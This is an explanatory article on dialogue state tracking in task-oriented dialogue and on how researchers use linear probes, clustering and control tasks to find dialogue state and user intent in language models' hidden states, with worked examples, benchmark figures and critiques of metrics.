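# Interpreting what large language models learn about dialogue state and user intent

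## Dialogue state, user intent and what can be read inside a language model

In a task-oriented dialogue, a user wants something done, such as finding a restaurant or booking a train. The dialogue state is the record, at a given turn, of what the user has asked for, including any details the user has added or changed along the way. For a long time, engineers built systems that wrote out this record before doing anything else. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, can hold the same conversation without writing out a record, which leaves nothing to look up when it gets something wrong. Researchers therefore look for the same information in the numbers the model computes while producing a reply.

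### A dialogue and its state

A user tells an assistant, "I'd like a cheap Italian restaurant in the north." The assistant replies that it has found one. The user then says, "Actually, make it the centre instead." The assistant offers a place in the centre, and the user asks, "What's the phone number?" The dialogue state after each of the three user turns is as follows.

| User turn | Domain | Intent | Price range | Food | Area | Requested |
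|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | restaurant | find restaurant | cheap | Italian | north | nothing |
| 2 | restaurant | find restaurant | cheap | Italian | centre | nothing |
| 3 | restaurant | find restaurant | cheap | Italian | centre | phone number |

The domain is the subject area of the task. Price range, food and area are slots, or details the task needs, and "cheap", "Italian" and "north" are the values the user gave for them. These slots are constraints that narrow the search. A user can also request information about a place the search has found, such as its phone number. Constraints stay in force until the user changes them, while a request, as *Scalable Neural Dialogue State Tracking* (2019) defines it, belongs to a single turn.

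In the second turn the user replaces a value. By the usual convention, which *SIM* (2019) follows, the latest value for a slot overwrites the earlier one. "North" is now a superseded value, and the record keeps no trace of it. Slots the user has never mentioned, such as the day of a booking, hold the value "none". If the user says that any day will do, the value becomes "don't care". The survey *Do you follow me?* (Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre, 2022) distinguishes this from "none" because the user has now expressed a view.

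The intent column labels what the user wants done. The label stays the same through all three turns and would change to "book restaurant" if the user asked for a reservation. Such labels are coarse, because user intent in the broader sense includes the purpose behind a request, such as feeding a party of twelve or eating in the ten minutes before a train, and the table has no column for that.

Dialogue state tracking is the task of writing out the state after each turn. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LLM-driven Dialogue State Tracking*, define a tracker as a function that takes the conversation so far and returns a value for every slot on a fixed list. If a system covers several domains, the list contains pairs such as restaurant-area and hotel-area, because a user may want a restaurant in the centre and a hotel in the north. A tracker often has to do more than match words. If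 a user asks for a cheap restaurant and then adds "and a hotel in the same price range", the tracker should set the hotel's price range to "cheap" even though the user didn't repeat the word.

Some trackers process the whole conversation at every turn, and others update the state they produced at the previous turn. If an updating tracker misses the switch to the centre, it can carry "north" into the third turn and beyond, which Feng and colleagues call error propagation.

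### Scoring a tracker

The standard score is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot and value in the predicted state is right. Suppose a tracker gets the first of three turns right, misses the change of area in the second, and still has "north" in the third. Its joint goal accuracy is 33%, because the second and third turns each have one wrong slot, even though price range and food are correct throughout.

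Other metrics score the same mistake less severely. Average goal accuracy scores each slot the user has filled separately, which here gives seven out of nine, or 78%. Slot accuracy also counts the slots that nobody mentioned. *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues, 2020) uses 30 domain-slot pairs; with a list of that length, the tracker gets 88 of 90 entries right, or 98%. Jacqmin and colleagues criticize both slot accuracy and joint goal accuracy. Slot accuracy makes a tracker look better than it is, since most slots are empty at most turns, and joint goal accuracy can count one early mistake against the tracker at every turn that follows. Still, joint goal accuracy is closer to what the user experiences, because a search for cheap Italian food in the north returns the wrong restaurants however many other slots are correct.

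Joint goal accuracy normally covers only the constraints, so a tracker that missed a user's request for a phone number would get the same score as one that caught it. For this reason, *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) scores the active intent and the requested slots separately.

### MultiWOZ and SGD

Two collections of labelled dialogues underlie most of the research. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 written conversations between pairs of crowd workers. One played a tourist with a list of wishes, and the other played a clerk with a database covering seven domains, including hotels, restaurants and trains. To search it, the clerk had to enter the tourist's constraints in a web form, and the contents of the form became the dialogue state labels. The researchers also provoked changes of mind by starting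 some tasks with constraints that no database entry could satisfy and giving the tourist an alternative to fall back on. These changes follow a failed search, whereas the user in the restaurant dialogue simply reconsiders.

The clerks were busy and often labelled the dialogue state wrongly. A first revision of the dataset, version 2.1, corrected about 32% of the state labels, and Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *MultiWOZ 2.2*, then found and fixed more errors in 17.3% of the utterances. Some labels contained values that the clerk mentioned only later in the conversation, and others contained times rounded to the nearest quarter of an hour. Some annotators entered every value that the user accepted, while others entered only those the user had stated. If the assistant in the restaurant dialogue had proposed a place by name and the user had then asked for its phone number, it would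 be unclear whether the name belonged in the state.

Version 2.2 added labels for the active intent and the requested information, and it allows several spellings of a value, so "18:00" and "6pm" can both count as correct. Some labels are still wrong, and in 2023 Feng and colleagues traced 70% of the ChatGPT errors they examined on version 2.2 to faulty labels. These labels affect more than benchmark rankings, because researchers who look for dialogue state inside a model check their results against the same labels.

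The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) reverses the procedure. Rastogi and colleagues used two programs, one simulating the user and the other the system, to outline each conversation, and crowd workers then rewrote the outlines in natural English. The labels come directly from the programs, so errors are rare. The training portion has 16,142 dialogues in 16 domains and 214 slots, compared with 24 slots in MultiWOZ. Each service has a schema, which is a plain-language description of its slots and intents, and the test portion includes services that never occur in training. One flight service may have a slot for the number of stops where another has a yes-or-no slot for direct flights, so the same conversation can have different correct states depending on the service.

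The dialogues are somewhat artificial because workers had to repeat the slot values word for word. This lets a program find exactly where the user stated a value, but it also keeps the language close to the labels and probably makes word-matching more effective than it would be with real customers. Even so, a tracker that matches words will not get far on the unfamiliar services. The baseline model of Rastogi and colleagues reached an average goal accuracy of 56% on SGD and a joint goal accuracy of 25%.

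Scores on MultiWOZ have risen slowly. Jacqmin and colleagues list joint goal accuracies on version 2.1 from 45.6% for a 2019 system to 61.0% for a 2022 system. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, reached 65.2% on version 2.2 by combining a graph network, a small text model and a prompted language model. In their comparison, the best approach that used only a language model reached 38.4%. They built their system on Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

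### From a written record to the bare conversation

The older systems passed each request through a series of separate components. In the design that Jacqmin and colleagues describe as typical, the first component detects the intent and picks out "cheap", "Italian" and "north"; a tracker adds them to the state; a third component decides what to do next, such as searching the database or asking a question; and a fourth turns that decision into a sentence. An early error affects every later step, but an engineer can open the record, see "area: north", and tell which component caused the error.

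Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, trace how designers first represented dialogue state as hand-picked slots and values, then as belief states, which spread probability over several possible states, and later as vectors that a neural network learned from raw text. These vectors were lists of numbers without labels, so dialogue state was already hard to read before today's language models.

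Hosseini-Asl and colleagues built SimpleTOD, a single language model that does the work of the whole pipeline but still writes out the dialogue state before choosing an action. The model first generates the state from the conversation as a list of domain, slot and value triples. The system queries the database with this state, and the model then generates an action from the conversation, the state and the search results. Finally, it generates the reply.

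A general-purpose language model needs no such step. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) gave models the conversation and told them to write search constraints on one line. After the second turn of the restaurant dialogue, a correct line in their format would be "domain: restaurant; area: centre; food: italian; pricerange: cheap". This looks like a dialogue state, and at a search turn it nearly is one. But the model writes the line afresh from the entire conversation, including the word "north", and no earlier component has settled which area applies.

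One could also ask the model to write out the state, but the answer would come from a separate run and need not match whatever determined the search. It also depends on how one asks. On the same MultiWOZ 2.2 conversations, Feng and colleagues found that ChatGPT's average goal accuracy was 95.9% when they requested one slot at a time and 81.5% when they requested all 49 at once, often because the model answered "none" for slots that had a value. A missing value in the output is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to pick it up from the conversation.

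### Hidden states and attention

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models in such studies, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so a dialogue of sixty tokens yields 1,680 hidden states and about six million numbers, none of which has a label such as "area".

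Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, a layer scores the tokens that token can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The vector for "restaurant" can therefore include information from "cheap" and "Italian". The model turns the last token's final vector into a score for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

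Models that generate text from left to right also use what Hosseini-Asl and colleagues describe as a causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to anything after it. Write h(i, l) for the hidden state of token i after layer l. h(i, l+1) depends only on h(1, l), h(2, l) and so on up to h(i, l). Since this holds at every layer, a later token cannot alter the hidden state of an earlier one. For example, the hidden states at the word "north" do not change when the user later asks for the centre.

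When a user changes the area from "north" to "centre", a written record of the dialogue state replaces the old value. A language model cannot erase "north" in this way, so it has to determine at a later token which area applies, and it can get this wrong. Dokme and Heck distinguish two places to look for the state. The mention site is the set of tokens where the user stated a value, and the decision site is the last token before the model generates its action. They point out that the causal mask freezes only the mention site. A model could therefore gather the current value of every slot at the decision site, much as a tracker would, but experiments are needed to show whether models do this.

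Such experiments require access to the hidden states, so in practice they mostly use open models. Dokme and Heck used eight, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Results from models of that size may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### Readable, used, or guessed from a cue

Suppose that the model correctly searches the centre. Concluding from this that it keeps track of the user's wishes would conflate three separate questions.

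One question is whether an observer could read the information from the model's hidden states alone, for example that the area is now the centre. Another is whether the model uses that information, since a network can carry facts that don't affect its output. After the user has dropped "north", an observer may well still be able to read it from the hidden states at the point where the user mentioned it. This is a fault in the model only if "north" still affects the search.

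A model can reach the correct answer by relying on a surface cue, which is a word, phrase or position that goes along with the right answer without determining it. In the restaurant dialogue, the rule "take the area mentioned last" gives the centre at every turn after the change, without any understanding of what the user meant by "instead". Researchers detect such rules with counterfactual pairs, two dialogues that differ in one controlled respect that changes the right answer. In the pairs that Dokme and Heck built for one of their experiments, the user first proposes a change and then, in the last turn, either confirms it or tells the assistant to ignore it and keep the first choice. The last-mention rule gets one dialogue of each pair right. It therefore scores 50% when each dialogue is scored separately, which could be mistaken for partial understanding, but zero when a pair counts only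 if both answers are right.

The main research methods address different questions. Researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, on a model's frozen hidden states to test whether a piece of information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract. They use attribution scores to estimate how much each input word or model component contributed to a particular prediction. In an intervention, they change the input, the attention or the hidden states to test whether the output changes when the information does.

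## Training a probe to read dialogue state

To train a probe, researchers run a model on dialogues whose state they know, save some of the model's hidden states, and fit a classifier that predicts the dialogue state from them. They test the classifier on dialogues it wasn't trained on. Researchers make most of the choices that affect the outcome before fitting the classifier, and these choices have varied so much that two "slot scores" may measure very different things.

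### What to predict

The annotations of MultiWOZ or SGD supply the labels. After the second turn of the restaurant dialogue, the domain is "restaurant", the intent is "find restaurant" and the value of the area slot is "centre". Each of these is a single label from a list. Slot presence can have several labels, since the user has constrained price range, food and area. Dialogue acts, which describe what an utterance does in the conversation, can too. For example, an assistant that recommends a restaurant and asks for a booking time performs two acts.

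Researchers also have to decide how much of the conversation the label covers. "What's the phone number?" mentions no constraint, so a label for that utterance alone would list none, while a label for the dialogue state would list three.

To read slot values, Dokme and Heck fit a separate probe for each slot, which chooses among the values on that slot's list. "Centre" therefore competes with "north" but not with "Italian". Such a probe can't predict a restaurant that is missing from its list, even if the model represents it clearly.

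### Where to read

The causal mask prevents the vectors at "north" from reflecting the later switch to the centre, so a probe for the current area has to read a later position, such as the decision site. A probe for what the user said at one moment can read the mention site, but it will partly be recognizing the word itself.

A restaurant name often spans several tokens, but the classifier needs one vector of fixed length. Researchers either use the vector of the name's last token or average the vectors of all its tokens (mean pooling). At the mention sites in Qwen2.5-7B, Dokme and Heck's value probes were right 97% of the time with averaging and 92% with the last token. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, also averaged, after removing padding and the markers for the start and end of the text. Averaging is riskier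 over longer text, because the average of a whole dialogue mixes values such as "north" and "centre" and may leave little sign of which came second.

The last layer is often a poor place to read dialogue state, even though it lies closest to the output. According to *Layer by Layer* (2025), some intermediate layer beats the final one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer often lies near the middle. Odonnat and colleagues ran more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models, comparing positions inside each layer as well as whole layers. For language models, one fixed position at 60% of the depth recovered 86% of the available improvement over the final hidden state. At that position, the layer has rescaled the vector but not yet passed it to its feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. These were general classification tasks, so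 60% is only a sensible starting point for dialogue state.

The "available improvement" in that comparison is an upper bound because the best position for each task was picked by its test score. Trying all 28 layers of a model on the test dialogues and reporting the best one also uses the test answers to make the choice. Dokme and Heck fixed one layer per model in advance, about 70% of the way up (layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B), and chose the remaining settings using separate development dialogues. A fixed layer may underestimate a model in which the information is strongest at a different layer.

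### Splitting by dialogue

Randomly splitting turns into training and test data could put the second turn of the restaurant dialogue in one set and the third in the other. Both turns have the same constraints and share nearly all their text, so the probe could recognize the dialogue and repeat the answer. The problem is worse at the mention site, where the causal mask makes the hidden state at "Italian" identical whether the user has spoken once or three times, so the same vector would appear in both sets.

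The remedy is to keep all turns of a dialogue in the same split. Dokme and Heck trained on 56,728 user turns from 8,432 MultiWOZ dialogues and set aside 999 dialogues for development and 999 for testing. The same difficulty arises in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which describes probes on the reasoning that a model writes out before answering a question. Hidden states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so the researchers divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four.

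### Fitting and scoring the classifier

Write h for the vector that the probe receives. A linear probe gives each label c a score

s(c) = w(c) · h + b(c),

which multiplies every number in h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Training sets the weights and constants. Where exactly one label is right, as with the domain or the value of one slot, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

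p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(k)), with the sum over all labels k.

Training then minimizes −log p(c) for the correct label. Where several labels can be right at once, as with slot presence or dialogue acts, the sigmoid function treats each label as its own yes-or-no question:

p(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(c))).

Here training minimizes −log p(c) for every label that applies and −log(1 − p(c)) for every label that doesn't, added together.

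Using a softmax across slots can hide information that the probe has found. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for price range, 1.5 for area and −1.0 for hotel stars. The sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.82 and 0.27, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the probe predicts price range and area. The softmax gives 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, and area falls below the cut-off only because price range scored higher. The opposite mistake, using sigmoids for the value of one slot, could lead the probe to predict both "north" and "centre", or neither.

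Because most slots are empty at most turns, a sigmoid probe can keep its training error low by predicting "absent" almost every time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports one remedy, training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The resulting probabilities are too high on natural data, where positives are rarer, and this matters to anyone who wants to act on them. Dokme and Heck adjusted one of their slot probes' probabilities with Platt calibration, which fits a second sigmoid on separate dialogues so that the probabilities match how often the slot is present.

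For single labels the usual score is accuracy. For sets it is micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all slots and turns:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the slots that the probe correctly reports, FP those it reports wrongly and FN those it misses. If the state contains price range, food and area and the probe reports price range, food and day, F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. Plain accuracy over 30 slots would be 93%, because 26 of the 28 correct answers are for empty slots.

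Researchers prefer a linear classifier because a stronger one could compute the dialogue state on its own from traces of the words in the model's activations. Even a linear probe could do this to some extent, since one for 35 slots on Qwen2.5-7B has about 125,000 weights. Researchers therefore compare probes with control tasks and with classifiers that receive only the text.

### Clustering instead of training

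Wu and Xiong (2020), in *Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models*, added a method that does not learn from labels. They grouped the vectors of utterances with k-means, an algorithm that places K centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps. They then compared the groups with the labels. If utterances with the same intent lie close together, the groups should match the intent labels.

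Mutual information measures the agreement. Let P(i, j) be the share of utterances that fall in cluster i and have label j, and let P(i) and P(j) be the shares of the cluster and the label. For a clustering A and a labelling B,

MI(A, B) = Σ P(i, j) log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ).

This is zero if knowing the cluster tells nothing about the label. Dividing by the mean of the two entropies, H(A) and H(B), which measure how evenly each division spreads the utterances, gives a number between 0 and 1. That number still has a flaw, which Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, demonstrated with 10,000 random clusterings for each number of clusters: the average score rose as the clusters became more numerous, though all of them were meaningless. Their correction subtracts E, the mutual information expected by chance:

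ANMI(A, B) = (MI(A, B) − E) / ( (H(A) + H(B))/2 − E ).

To find E, they keep the sizes of all clusters and label groups fixed and shuffle the utterances. The probability that a cluster of size a and a label group of size b share exactly n of the N utterances is then C(a, n) × C(N − a, b − n) / C(N, b), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x.

Take eight utterances, four about restaurants and four about trains. K-means puts three restaurant utterances and one train utterance in the first cluster, and the reverse in the second. With logarithms to base 2, both entropies are 1, and

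MI = 2 × (3/8) × log(1.5) + 2 × (1/8) × log(0.5) = 0.189.

There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight utterances for the first cluster. Two of them match the labels perfectly and have a mutual information of 1, 32 give a three-to-one division like the one above, and 36 divide both topics evenly and score 0. The expected value is therefore (2 × 1 + 32 × 0.189) / 70 = 0.115, and

ANMI = (0.189 − 0.115) / (1 − 0.115) = 0.083.

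Six of the eight utterances are grouped with their own kind, but the score is close to zero because 34 of the 70 random groupings do at least as well. With thousands of utterances in the same proportions, E falls almost to zero and the score rises to 0.19. The cluster names don't affect the score. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.adjusted_mutual_info_score*, which implements the formula in Python, returns 1.0 for two identical divisions even if one labels the groups 0 and 1 and the other labels them 1 and 0.

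### Twelve models from 2020

Wu and Xiong applied both methods to 12 language models with 12 to 125 million parameters. Some were variants of BERT, which fills in missing words using the words on both sides. Others were variants of GPT-2, which predicts the next word, as today's chat models do. Five of the 12 had additional training on conversations. For each utterance, the researchers read only the model's final layer. For BERT-type models, they took the vector of a special first token that is meant to summarize the input. For GPT-type models, they averaged the vectors of all tokens, which worked better than using the last token's vector. The labels for domains, slots and dialogue acts came from MultiWOZ. The intent labels came from a separate dataset of short requests, with 150 intents and an extra class for requests that fit none of them.

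With the trained classifier, most models scored above 75% micro-F1 on the assistant's dialogue acts, but all scored below 30% on the slots in the assistant's utterances. Clustering gave a similar ranking. Averaged over the 12 models and seven values of K from 4 to 256, the adjusted mutual information was 0.226 for dialogue acts, 0.193 for intents, 0.086 for domains and 0.077 for slots. Wu and Xiong concluded that the models hold more information about intents and dialogue acts than about slots.

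The figures support this only loosely. The researchers gave each utterance a single label for clustering by treating every combination of slots as a separate label, so "food" and "food and price range" were as different as "food" and "departure time". Intents and slots also came from different datasets. Requests in the intent dataset are meant to make sense alone, while utterances in the slot dataset may depend on earlier turns. For example, "Actually, make it the centre instead" doesn't reveal whether the user wants a restaurant or a hotel. Averaging the scores over K makes them harder still to interpret. Five equally common domains in 256 equal clusters would score only about 0.45 even if no cluster mixed two domains, because the measure also penalizes splitting one domain into about fifty clusters.

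The averages also hide large differences between models. ConveRT, trained to pick the right reply in 727 million Reddit exchanges, scored above 0.7 for intents with 128 clusters, while most models stayed below 0.2. A version of BERT with similar training on task-oriented dialogues scored highest for domains, at about 0.4, but its training data included MultiWOZ, which may have given it an advantage. ConveRT had no such advantage for intents, so its result is better evidence that training to choose replies brings utterances with the same purpose closer together.

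### Why GPT-2 did well on one test and badly on the other

GPT-2 and its conversational variant DialoGPT had respectable classifier scores but almost the worst clustering scores. K-means clustering weights each dimension of the vector by how much it varies, while a trained classifier can give a large weight to a dimension that varies little and ignore one that varies a lot.

If utterances were points on a sheet of paper, long ones might lie far to the right and short ones far to the left, with restaurant utterances slightly above the middle line and train utterances slightly below it. K-means with two clusters would separate long from short and score near zero on domains, while a linear classifier would find the horizontal line and get every domain right. This resembles one of Wu and Xiong's three proposed explanations, that GPT-2's vectors may group by some untested factor, with the classes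 of interest scattered similarly inside each group. The other two are that the clusters may have shapes the algorithms handle badly, or that the vectors may contain noise that training with labels easily removes.

The likely cause, found in later work, is a few dimensions with extreme values. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed that one to five of these "rogue dimensions" dominate measures of distance and similarity in GPT-2, BERT and two other models. Removing three of the 768 dimensions from GPT-2's final layer changed the similarities between words so much that the new similarities explained only 23% of the variation in the old ones. The rogue dimensions correlated with word position and punctuation, but they did not dominate the model's predictions. Standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, largely fixed the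 problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) removed such dimensions from nineteen text encoders and found that they account for much of the disagreement between similarity measures.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared single words rather than clustering dialogues, so the link to GPT-2's poor result is an inference, though a good one. In any case, a low clustering score is weak evidence that a model lacks some information, because it shows only that the information does not dominate the distances between vectors.

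### Probing models that learned to chat

Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, studied what networks learn when trained to produce replies. They trained small networks (about 14 million parameters) and larger ones (about 70 million, pretrained on Wikipedia) on everyday English dialogues. They then froze the networks and fitted a two-layer classifier for each of eight tasks: the type of answer a question calls for, contradiction between speakers, dialogue acts in MultiWOZ, intents in SGD, intents of single requests, the reference of a pronoun, sentiment, and topic. They averaged the representations of the earlier utterances and of the current one separately, then joined the two averages so the classifier could tell old information from new.

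For comparison, Saleh and colleagues gave the same classifier GloVe vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. With these vectors, the classifier scored 70.5% on SGD intents and 91.6% on MultiWOZ dialogue acts. With the best large network, it scored 75.9% and 92.0%, but only when it received the network's word vectors along with the encoder output, the representation from which the network generates a reply. Over all eight tasks, the averages were 74.5% for GloVe and 75.9% for the best network. Saleh and colleagues concluded that the networks have difficulty with basic conversational skills. The results more safely support a narrower conclusion, that for most of these labels the networks added little to what a classifier can infer from the words alone.

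The same caution applies to their second experiment, in which they trained the networks on dialogues with the utterances in random order. Average probe accuracy fell by at most two points, which they took as a sign that the networks make little use of turn-taking. But tasks that a classifier can solve from averaged word vectors are unlikely to show whether a network has learned anything about order. The networks also became only slightly worse at predicting the text of normally ordered dialogues, which is better evidence that they make little use of turn-taking.

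Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2021), in *Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information*, probed for information closer to dialogue state. They trained five networks with 11 to 41 million parameters to generate the next utterance in MultiWOZ, and probed them with logistic regression before and after training. Four were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The fifth was a Transformer, the attention-based design used in today's language models. The table gives F1 in percent for the plain LSTM and the Transformer, where "trained" means after the last round of training.

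| What the probe predicts | LSTM, untrained | LSTM, trained | Transformer, untrained | Transformer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current topic | 35.9 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 32.1 |
| Slots the user gave recently | 39.7 | 66.0 | 45.6 | 26.2 |
| Values of those slots | 32.0 | 41.9 | 30.6 | 22.1 |
| All slots so far | 29.5 | 51.6 | 62.9 | 21.3 |
| All values so far | 13.3 | 19.5 | 39.6 | 5.1 |

The Transformer's replies were closer to the human ones than the LSTM's, with a BLEU score (a measure of word overlap) of 29.4 against 15.8, but its probe scores fell during training. The researchers inferred that LSTMs preserve information about the task better. However, an untrained Transformer with random weights scored highest on "all slots so far". The average of its token vectors still reflects which words occurred, and a linear classifier can apparently infer many slots from that. Training seems to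 have made the words harder to extract. The trained Transformer's low score doesn't prove that it had lost the information, because it could use each token's separate vector to generate its reply, while the probe received only their average.

Saleh and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which networks that predicted text better also had better probe scores. Neither result is conclusive, because both come from a few small networks and the two groups measured text quality differently.

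### Comparing these scores with later ones

The early studies established that probe results depend heavily on the words and on the pooling, and that good replies and high probe scores do not always occur together. They cannot show where a current model represents a user's constraints. The models in later studies, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, are at least fifty times larger, have learned from far more text, and receive the whole conversation. In contrast, Parthasarathi and colleagues cut the input to the last 100 tokens, so in a long dialogue some of the slots their probe was supposed to find never reached the network.

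Slot scores have risen since 2020, but the task has changed with them.

| | Wu and Xiong | Parthasarathi and colleagues | Dokme and Heck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots to predict | mentioned in one assistant utterance | given recently by the user | constrained at any point so far |
| Number of slot labels | 18 | 37 | 35 |
| Input to the model | the utterance | last 100 tokens | the conversation |
| Vector | summary of the final layer | final state or average of the encoder | last token before the action, at about 70% depth |
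| Slot F1 | below 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.66 | 0.75 to 0.81 |

Some of the difference surely comes from better models, but the table doesn't show how much. The labels could also account for part of it. Constraints carry over between turns, so a cumulative label usually contains more slots than a label for a single utterance, and a probe that always guessed the most common slots would get a higher F1 on cumulative labels.

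## Checking that the probe reads more than the words

A high probe score may reveal little about the model. The probe may compute the answer itself, which is why researchers prefer linear classifiers. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a flexible enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the whole input. The words alone may also be enough to predict the answer. The label "centre" nearly always goes with the word "centre", and a program that counts words would discover this without any language model. Researchers have several checks for these problems, but most of them rule out less than they seem to.

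### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can simply memorize. Their real task was to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word and kept it wherever the word occurred. Nothing about the language predicts these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

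selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point.

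Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), and it was almost as accurate on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors (96.3%). But selectivity was highest for the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. This suggests that the probe relied less on word identity in the second layer.

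In a dialogue, one could give each food a random label and train a probe to predict that label from the words where the user names the food. The probe would probably do almost as well as on the real values, since both tasks only require it to recognize "Italian". The high scores Dokme and Heck obtained at the words where users mention a value therefore mainly show that the word is recognizable there.

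At the decision site, every vector comes from the same token, so there is no word to attach a random label to. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* describes two controls for a similar case. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning leads to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by estimating position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

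Turn number could play the same role in dialogue, because users have usually stated more constraints by the sixth turn than by the second. Shuffling the labels among all sixth turns would show how much of a slot probe's score comes from turn number.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity as a measure because the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer. This makes the task quite unlike language, where "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Random tags depend on word identity, which the hidden states contain, so a high control score is not entirely due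 to the probe. Selectivity is most useful for choosing between probes on the same hidden states, and it does not measure how much the model knows.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

A simpler check is to shuffle the labels across examples and train the probe again. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for networks trained on artificial tasks, including tracking whether a count is odd or even. On that task, probes trained on the real labels were at least 99.97% accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. This makes it unlikely that the probe memorized its training data or that test answers leaked into it. But shuffling also separates the labels from the words, so a probe that only detects the word "centre" would easily pass.

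Dokme and Heck restricted a linear probe to 32 directions in the hidden state, which they either learned from the labels or picked at random. The table gives F1 for Qwen2.5-7B at the decision site.

| What the probe predicts | Full hidden state | 32 learned directions | 32 directions, shuffled labels | 32 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 0.956 | 0.812 | 0.715 | 0.591 |
| Constrained slots | 0.794 | 0.425 | 0.265 | 0.125 |
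| Requested information | 0.707 | 0.336 | 0.064 | 0.036 |

The score for requested information is better evidence than the domain score that the training found something specific, even though it is less than half as high. It is about nine times the score that random directions give. The domain score of 0.812 is the highest of the three in its column, but random directions already give 0.591.

Random networks raise the bar further. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a large enough network with random weights also lets a linear probe succeed, because among very many random combinations of the input some mixture will approximate almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, the input depended on two known numbers. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units. They therefore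 propose reversing the prediction, to ask how much of the variation in the network's features f the known factors z explain:

reverse R² = 1 − (variance of f left over after the best linear prediction from z) / (total variance of f).

The reverse score was about 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 0.2 for the random one, although the ordinary probe did equally well on both. A low reverse score would not prove that a language model ignores the area of a restaurant, because a hidden state also carries much other information. Kutluozen and colleagues also worked with simulations and vision models, not dialogue. But their argument helps explain why an untrained Transformer gave the best probe score for "all slots so far" in the experiments of Parthasarathi and colleagues. It also makes an untrained copy of the model a sensible baseline.

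### Reading layer 0

At layer 0, the input to the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token. The token at the decision site is part of a fixed template and the same in every dialogue, so a layer 0 probe there should fail. Dokme and Heck's value probes were right about 2% of the time at layer 0, compared with 18% to 31% at the layers they had chosen for the main analysis. The information the probes read at those layers must have come from earlier in the conversation.

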